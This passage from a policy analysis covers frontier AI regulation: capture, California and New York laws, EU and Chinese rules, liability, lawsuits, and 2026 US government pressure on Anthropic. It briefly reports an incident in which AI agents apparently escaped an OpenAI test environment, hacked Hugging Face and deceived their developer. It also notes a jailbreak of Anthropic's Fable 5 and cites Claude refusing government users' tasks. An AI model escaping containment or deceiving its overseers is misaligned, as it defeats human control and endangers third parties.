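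Such spending can influence people who never receive any of it. When Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund opponents of what it called misguided regulation, one expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took it as opposition to any rules for general-purpose AI. A legislator who expects a well-funded opponent might drop a bill, and nobody could trace the decision to a donation. But in 2026 the AI companies were funding both sides of the debate, so they can't all have been seeking the same policy.

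### Do developers want strict rules or none?

Critics accuse AI developers of two opposite things. One group says that they exaggerate the danger to obtain heavy rules that only large companies can afford. The other says that they talk about safety in public while lobbying against any rule that would constrain them. The positions they have taken in public give some idea of which is closer to the truth:

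| Date | What the developer wanted | Which charge it fits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asks the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models | Heavy rules, though he wanted to spare small companies |
| 2022–2023 | OpenAI asks EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Avoiding rules |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047, California's first major frontier safety bill | Avoiding rules |
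| 2024 | Anthropic asks for a weaker SB 1047, then says the amended bill's benefits probably outweigh its costs | Partly avoiding rules |
| March 2025 | OpenAI asks the federal government to shield developers from state laws | Avoiding rules |
| September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53, which mostly requires transparency | Neither very well |

Apart from Altman's testimony, little on this list supports the first charge. The governor vetoed SB 1047, and the bill that Anthropic later endorsed was much milder. Only three of the experts in the 2024 interviews discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One of them said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps most rivals out.

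In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a single national standard, that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

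The exemption is a strong answer to the claim about startups, since a company trying to crush small rivals would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them. But a company can also use regulation against rivals its own size. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to pay for it too. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework, so SB 53 cost it less than it cost a large developer that had none. This would give Anthropic a selfish reason to support the law, but it doesn't suggest that the law is bad. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would also need to show that the law moved policy away from the public interest, and he didn't.

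Accusing others of capture can itself be a form of lobbying. *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses its title as a name for the tactic of alleging capture to defeat a rule. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a former official, and lighter rules would suit many investors. An interest in the outcome doesn't make Sacks or Anthropic wrong, but it is a reason to judge both by the text of the laws they support.

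The policy researcher Dean Ball shares some of Sacks's doubts about regulation, but writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and have more often exploited existing rules. *Law Proofing the Future* is more pessimistic, and predicts that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape any rules meant to restrain them. These views are compatible, because a company can oppose a law until it looks certain to pass, and then shape the final version to suit it better than its rivals.

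So far, the second charge fits most large developers better. Anthropic is a partial exception, and its position has become less one-sided in its own favor as it has called for outside audits of every frontier developer, including itself. The real test would be whether a developer supports a rule that would burden it more than its competitors.

### Giving outsiders a seat

Cooperation and capture grow under the same conditions. When the same officials deal with the same companies for years and have discretion over how to treat them, they can build trust, but they can also become too friendly. Governments can reduce the risk of capture by rotating staff, limiting their discretion or having one agency cover many industries. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) points out that each of these remedies also makes cooperation harder.

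Their alternative is **tripartism**, which brings in a public interest group as a third party. The group gets the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the same right to take violators to court. It can therefore see and challenge favors that officials do for companies.

The group doesn't need to attend everything. In the early 1980s, an Australian consumer federation could send people to only about 50 of the committees that wrote the country's product standards. It sometimes declined a seat but asked to see the drafts. The standards body had reason to warn the federation about safety problems, because it would probably find out later and make trouble.

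Ayres and Braithwaite also concluded that some capture is desirable. Scholz's pollution game, with one invented change, can illustrate why. Suppose lobbying has made the agency care about the firm's costs, and it will now tolerate k extra tons of pollution to save the firm $1 million. As before, being strict costs the firm $2 million more than being flexible, and strictness removes an extra 25 tons if the firm evades the rules. But suppose strictness removes only 10 extra tons, instead of 25, if the firm complies.

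The agency will be flexible with a complying firm if 2k is more than 10, and strict with an evading firm if 2k is less than 25. If the firm moves first and knows how the agency will respond, there are three possible results:

| Value of k | How the agency behaves | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Strict with everyone | Evades: 75 tons removed, at a cost of $3 million |
| Between 5 and 12.5 | Flexible if the firm complies, strict if it evades | Complies: 100 tons removed, at a cost of $2 million |
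| Above 12.5 | Flexible with everyone | Evades: 50 tons removed, at a cost of $1 million |

A little sympathy for the firm stops the agency from exploiting the firm's cooperation, which benefits both the firm and the public, but too much stops the agency from punishing evasion. With Scholz's original figures, the beneficial range disappears because the agency would lose its reasons to exploit cooperation and to punish evasion at the same level of sympathy. So the argument shows that capture can help, but not that it usually does. A watchdog group could help keep the agency in the beneficial range by exposing officials who let evaders off.

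Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical, and attempts at something similar have had mixed results. In the 1980s, the EPA began inviting companies and environmental groups to negotiate some rules together. Critics complained of a "closed shop" that excluded everyone who wasn't invited. Coglianese later found that people had sued over six of the 12 rules the EPA completed this way, a higher rate than for its rules in general. Negotiation among three parties doesn't guarantee that no one will sue, although some lawsuits may be a sign that the parties weren't too close to one another.

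Choosing the third party is also difficult. Ayres and Braithwaite mention proposals to let voters decide, through party platforms or by giving each citizen a voucher to assign to a group. In AI, many of the groups with enough technical skill depend on a few donors. One of the largest, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Several groups with different funders would be safer than one. They would also need access to confidential material, which outsiders did not get when the EU excluded them from its workshops with developers.

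### Capture at a distance, and by the government

Keeping officials away from companies would block some channels of influence. Fewer private meetings would mean fewer friendships, and formal hearings leave records that journalists and courts can examine. But an arm's-length regulator still needs information from the industry, and its budget still comes from politicians whom the industry can lobby. The Civil Aeronautics Board ran formal licensing proceedings but still protected existing airlines. After years of fighting carmakers in court, NHTSA ended up requiring mostly what they were already installing.

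Keeping regulators at a distance from companies may only move the lobbying from the agency to the legislature. A company that can't persuade an inspector can try to get a weak definition into the statute, where it will be harder to change. The money spent on the 2026 elections was aimed at the people who would write AI laws rather than those who test models. Binding rules written at arm's length are therefore not clearly safer from capture than a working group of officials and engineers, though they are usually easier for outsiders to inspect.

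A regulator can also serve the government's political interests instead of the public's. In 1972, President Nixon said on tape that the Washington Post's parent company would have trouble renewing its television licenses because of the newspaper's Watergate coverage. Some of his allies then challenged the licenses of two of the company's stations in Florida. The company kept the licenses but spent heavily to defend them. An official with the power to block an AI model or impose export controls could make similar threats against its developer.

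AI companies already have reason to worry about government retaliation. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. Even without retaliation, policy can change with each administration. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that in 2023 American officials revised their process for designating financial companies as systemically important, then proposed reversing part of the change in 2026.

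Some protections against industry influence make political abuse easier. If the president can fire a regulator at will, a new administration can quickly remove officials who are too close to companies, but it can also remove those who refuse to punish its critics. Fixed terms make both kinds of removal harder. A clear statutory test for restricting a model, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would help limit both favors to companies and threats against them. These safeguards would also slow the regulator down, so it would need the power to impose temporary restrictions in an emergency and publish its full reasons soon afterward.

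## Binding laws, penalties and lawsuits

A clear statute gives officials less room to favor or threaten a company, but few governments have passed one for frontier AI. California and New York mainly require large developers to describe their safety practices and then follow them. The European Union also requires them to reduce serious risks. China requires companies to get the authorities' approval before launching a public chatbot.

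| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | August 2023 |
| **Who has the heaviest duties** | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Any public service that could sway public opinion |
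| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
| **Who enforces it** | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration |
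| **Can officials take a model off the market?** | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue risks a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005% of its revenue. The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the same limit whether a developer files a document late or ignores its own safety framework. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a developer more than the fine.

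Officials have hardly used these laws yet. By early November 2026, the AI Office had only sent questions to developers. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's much older Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### Approval before launch in China

Under China's rules, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion must assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but it works much like a license in practice because officials test the model themselves and can refuse to register it.

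Under a 2024 technical standard, companies need to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination and stealing trade secrets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

A government can therefore check hundreds of AI services before launch without stopping an industry. But the Chinese tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, especially about politics. The rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, so they wouldn't cover an escape from a test environment like OpenAI's. Companies also have little chance of overturning the regulator's decisions in court, whereas American carmakers managed to overturn safety standards that way. This makes the system faster but also makes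 political abuse easier.

### The bill California vetoed

California nearly adopted a much stronger law, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

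The bill would also have required developers to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

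OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Developers who let the public download their models feared being held responsible for what others did with them, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned of damage to academic research. In August, Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and, as Anthropic had suggested, limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. According to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), the Assembly then passed the bill by 49 votes to 15; Elon Musk supported it, and Representative Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco opposed it.

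Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The worry is reasonable, but it's an argument for covering more models. The law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it also leaves out small models.

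### What the weaker law left out

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would disclose how they manage risk and outsiders would check those disclosures.

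Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this advice until its final weeks. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) lists the last round of amendments, which

- removed independent audits, due to start in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
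- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

California's law still relies on trust in AI companies, but the Legislature removed most of the verification, even though the working group had concluded that the industry needed outside evaluation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had already vetoed a stronger bill. Asking experts what would work and bargaining with companies over what they would tolerate are both forms of consultation, but in California the bargaining weakened the law.

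New York also weakened its bill. The version its legislature passed in 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She negotiated amendments that cut the fines by 90% and brought the rest of the bill close to California's law.

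The attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in the narrower definition of an incident. Since nobody was hurt, SB 53 would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena argue that this is hard to establish from one break-in that did limited damage, and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Officials would often be unable to tell whether an incident met this test unless the developer reported it.

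SB 1047 would have come closer. Its list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. An incident could count without hurting anyone, but it had to increase the risk of serious harm.

Compromise gave California a law, SB 53, that companies could comply with immediately and other states copied. Anthropic supported it partly because it relied on disclosure instead of technical mandates. After the attack, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

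Newsom has also changed his mind, and in November 2026 he released recommendations from a new expert panel that would bring back much of what he vetoed, including mandatory outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline to 48 hours, let officials order an emergency shutdown, and have the state consider assigning auditors to companies, as Gujarat did. Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the panel's work on independent evaluation.

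### Making developers pay for harm

A government can also regulate through liability, which makes a company pay for the damage it causes. In principle, officials don't have to know which precautions work, because the developer knows most about its models and will take any precaution that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid.

This incentive weakens when the damage would exceed everything the company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a disaster by d. The disaster would cause harm H, and the developer has assets A, which are smaller than H. The precaution is worthwhile for society if

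c < dH,

but the developer can't lose more than it has, so if it cares only about money, it will take the precaution only if

c < dA.

If a disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the developer has $100 billion, a precaution that lowers the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth up to $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer. The gap widens if a court might not hold the developer responsible, for instance because a terrorist misused its model.

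Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy, since insurers can charge careless developers more. But insurers also have limited assets. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) quotes a complaint citing a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example above, the developer could not pay $900 billion of the harm. If one escape in 1,000 led to the disaster, a court would have to add about $900 million in damages for each escape to cover that amount. Nobody knows the real ratio, so a judge would be guessing. Large penalties for near misses also give developers a strong reason to hide them, whereas the aviation reporting system works because pilots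 get lenient treatment.

California is seeking much smaller sums. It wants $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would be $200,000 if each of the roughly 80 known incidents counted as one violation, but courts can count each misleading statement to the public separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same kind of law, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices, the Associated Press reported.

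Lawsuits are slow, too. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle a case that California and other states had brought in 2023 over features they said addicted children, according to the Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids* (2026). The sum is large enough for any company to take seriously, but the settlement came about three years after the states sued.

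Litigation may be more useful for what it uncovers. Before a trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. In 1999, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued the chemical company DuPont. A court ordered the company to hand over about 110,000 pages, which showed that it had known for decades about the dangers of a chemical used to make Teflon. The farmer's lawyer sent the evidence to the EPA, and in 2005 DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle claims that it had withheld information from the agency.

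If California's case survives, a judge could order OpenAI to answer the questions it allegedly avoided, and punish it for refusing. The public might still learn little, because judges often keep trade secrets sealed and companies may settle before the most damaging evidence comes out.

### Lawsuits to stop development

Some plaintiffs are suing to prevent a disaster. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. They argue that building systems the companies can't control is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance, and they quote the companies' leaders on the danger.

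The nonprofits must first show they have a right to sue. In California, private parties can sue over unfair competition only if they have lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This argument could succeed, since the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

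The remedy is a bigger obstacle. To order a complete freeze, a judge would have to define "more capable", monitor five companies' research, and weigh a possible catastrophe against the certain harm of stopping. Judges rarely take on that much, and the order wouldn't bind any other developer. A freeze therefore seems unlikely, though a narrower order about test environments seems more plausible.

States have made narrower requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion is still pending. The Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI reasons to pause, but being in court probably made it harder to resume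 early.

### Do the objections to binding rules hold up?

SB 53's definition of an incident was narrow from the start, and it failed within seven months of taking effect. The speed of AI therefore wasn't the main problem, although the failure seems to support critics who say that laws can't keep up. The law also made the definition hard to fix. Each year, a state department must review which developers and models the law should cover, but it can only make recommendations, and its review doesn't include the definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have a limited power to update reporting rules themselves.

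The complaint that compliance becomes paperwork has better support. Trade groups protested that a developer could pay $1 million for a "paperwork error". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates stronger rules, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Both objections are to a law that regulates documents more than conduct. For example, an incident report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

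*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this kind of law as a way to gather evidence for later ones. It is fair to judge SB 53 by whether it produces that evidence, but it is too early to tell. California's emergency office will publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027.

Companies haven't left California. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all venture capital in the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weak evidence of how companies would react to strict rules, because complying with SB 53 costs them so little. But moving would be a poor way to avoid a strict law that, like SB 1047, covered any developer doing business in the state.

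A developer can withhold a product from a market more easily than it can relocate. In 2024, Meta decided against an EU release of a model that could handle images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute was over privacy law, but a developer could respond to safety rules in the same way.

The most influential objection to binding rules in Washington is that foreign rivals will gain. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Chinese companies must register their public chatbots before launch and still compete with American companies, so binding rules don't automatically ruin an industry.

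How much a rival gains depends on what the rule delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and must submit each model for 30 days of testing before release. If they can train the next model in the meantime, every release comes 30 days later, but the delays don't accumulate. A ban on training, however, shortens the lead by a month for every month it lasts if rivals continue. The competition argument is therefore strong against the freeze that Public Citizen wants, unless China agrees to one too, but weak against incident reports, audits and short tests. Rules that make developers protect their model weights could even help preserve the lead by making it harder for rivals to steal models.

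### Federal preemption and the next Congress

Opponents of state AI laws have tried several times to get the federal government to override, or preempt, them. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for 10 years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. Supporters then tried to attach a similar measure to a defense bill, and 36 attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. The FRONTIER Act is the latest attempt at preemption. Unlike the 2025 proposals, it would replace state duties with federal ones.

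A single federal law has advantages. National security officials can examine classified evidence that no state could handle, and a developer can't easily build a different model for each state. But the "patchwork" that Houchin complained of is hard to find in frontier safety laws. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words, and California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's law also lets its emergency office accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule. The case for preemption is much stronger when Congress has something better to replace the state laws with.

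Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published one possible replacement on October 7, 2026. Under her framework, the federal standards agency NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, including ones for preventing agents from escaping test environments. Developers would have to give government and independent experts the access they need to test models continuously, and auditors would verify that a developer met the standards before it released a model. She also wants a hotline to China for AI emergencies, modeled on the Cold War link with Moscow, according to MeriTalk.

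The framework would give American testers the legal right of access they lack and add the verification that California dropped. But it isn't yet a bill, and it leaves penalties undecided. An aide said they could be civil or criminal, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework would also need far more expert staff than NIST's testing center has now.

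Democrats won control of Congress in November, so Cantwell could chair the Commerce Committee from January 2027. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won Pelosi's seat and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump would have to sign any bill that passed. He has so far encouraged companies to regulate themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails.

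A deal is possible. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who now chairs the committee, has said he wants "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard that deals with the state laws. Democrats might accept preemption in return for mandatory testing with real penalties, but they would be trading laws that states can strengthen for one that a later Congress or administration could leave unenforced. If the parties can't agree, California will probably move first. Its legislators return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on full incident reporting and the power to shut models down.

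## Executive pressure on developers without a statute

Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law, but in 2026 the Trump administration put heavy pressure on developers using powers meant for military purchasing and export control. In February, officials punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on how the military could use its models. In June, they forced the company to take a new model offline because they thought its safeguards were too weak.

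### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI could make possible.

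According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on February 24. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

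Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. They reached opposite results:

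| | Federal court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has to pose the risk, under the law in question** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Procedures the Pentagon skipped** | Anthropic deserved a hearing first | The omission was harmless |
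| **Result** | Struck down the designation and the wider ban | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found the government's evidence thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo in which an official complained, among other things, that Anthropic had been "increasingly hostile" in the press. The day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it.

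The appeals court deferred much more to the Pentagon. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and interpreted unclear parts of the law in the government's favor. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

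The courts disagree about whether the Pentagon violated Anthropic's right to free speech, partly because they were judging different things. Anthropic's refusal is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could do so. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical technology shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. But these reasons don't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which Lin found he had no authority to do.

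Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

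The dispute was about military purchasing, but it showed every developer what defying the administration could cost. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### From Mythos to the June order

On April 7, after briefing senior officials, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work. By mid-April, Amodei was discussing cooperation at the White House, and news reports said that the NSA had begun using Mythos. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was still arguing in court that Anthropic was a security risk.

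Mythos also led the White House to prepare an executive order on frontier models. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that in late May the White House abruptly postponed a draft nearly identical to the order Trump later signed. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the version Trump signed on June 2 allowed 30 (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

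Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which are powerful enough to qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. Developers then choose whether to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order has no penalty for companies that decline, though they may find it harder to win government contracts.

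The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers 10 days later.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it.

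Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that three days later, the Commerce Department's export bureau sent Anthropic a private "is-informed" letter. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a license to export a particular product, and it takes effect immediately. This one barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

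The controls followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives both sides' accounts of what happened next. Officials said the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos and that Anthropic dismissed their concerns. They had warned the company that this release would be the first test of the new order. One official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said it had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat.

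A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said that officials at first gave no details when they asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Both accounts of Anthropic's conduct could be partly true, because a company can be willing to fix a flaw but not to withdraw the product in the meantime. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Officials could reasonably have seen that as defiance. But 90 minutes is very little time for Anthropic to evaluate a problem that it says nobody had described to it.

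The evidence about the danger favors Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the software flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding. Amazon's researchers had also gotten Fable to show how to exploit one flaw, and Anthropic says every other model it tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that's right, the ban kept foreigners from getting help that a Chinese company already offered.

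Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The government hasn't published evidence for its claim. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but CAISI can no longer publish its assessments, so the public has to rely on the company's account.

### The settlement and its cost

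The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The settlement had four main results:

| Result | What it involves | Did it need coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| New safety classifier | A smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time | Probably not, though pressure may have made Anthropic work faster |
| Early government access | Officials can test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff | Mostly not, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years |
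| Faster reporting | Anthropic promptly tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | Perhaps, because a company gains little by announcing its own flaws |
| Severity scale for jailbreaks | A proposal that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | No, but the shutdown gave the companies a reason to start |

The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

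- **Capability gain.** How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
- **Breadth.** How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much skill and effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic wrote them during a dispute, and using them would help it win. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero for capability gain. The proposal also doesn't say what score would justify taking a model offline, the point the two sides had disagreed about. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises only to start work on a fix immediately.

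The shutdown is the only part of the episode that clearly required coercion. Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it lost. Few customers can have depended on Fable, because it had been available for only three days and older Claude models kept working, though Greenberg Traurig warned of disruption at companies whose software switches automatically to the newest model.

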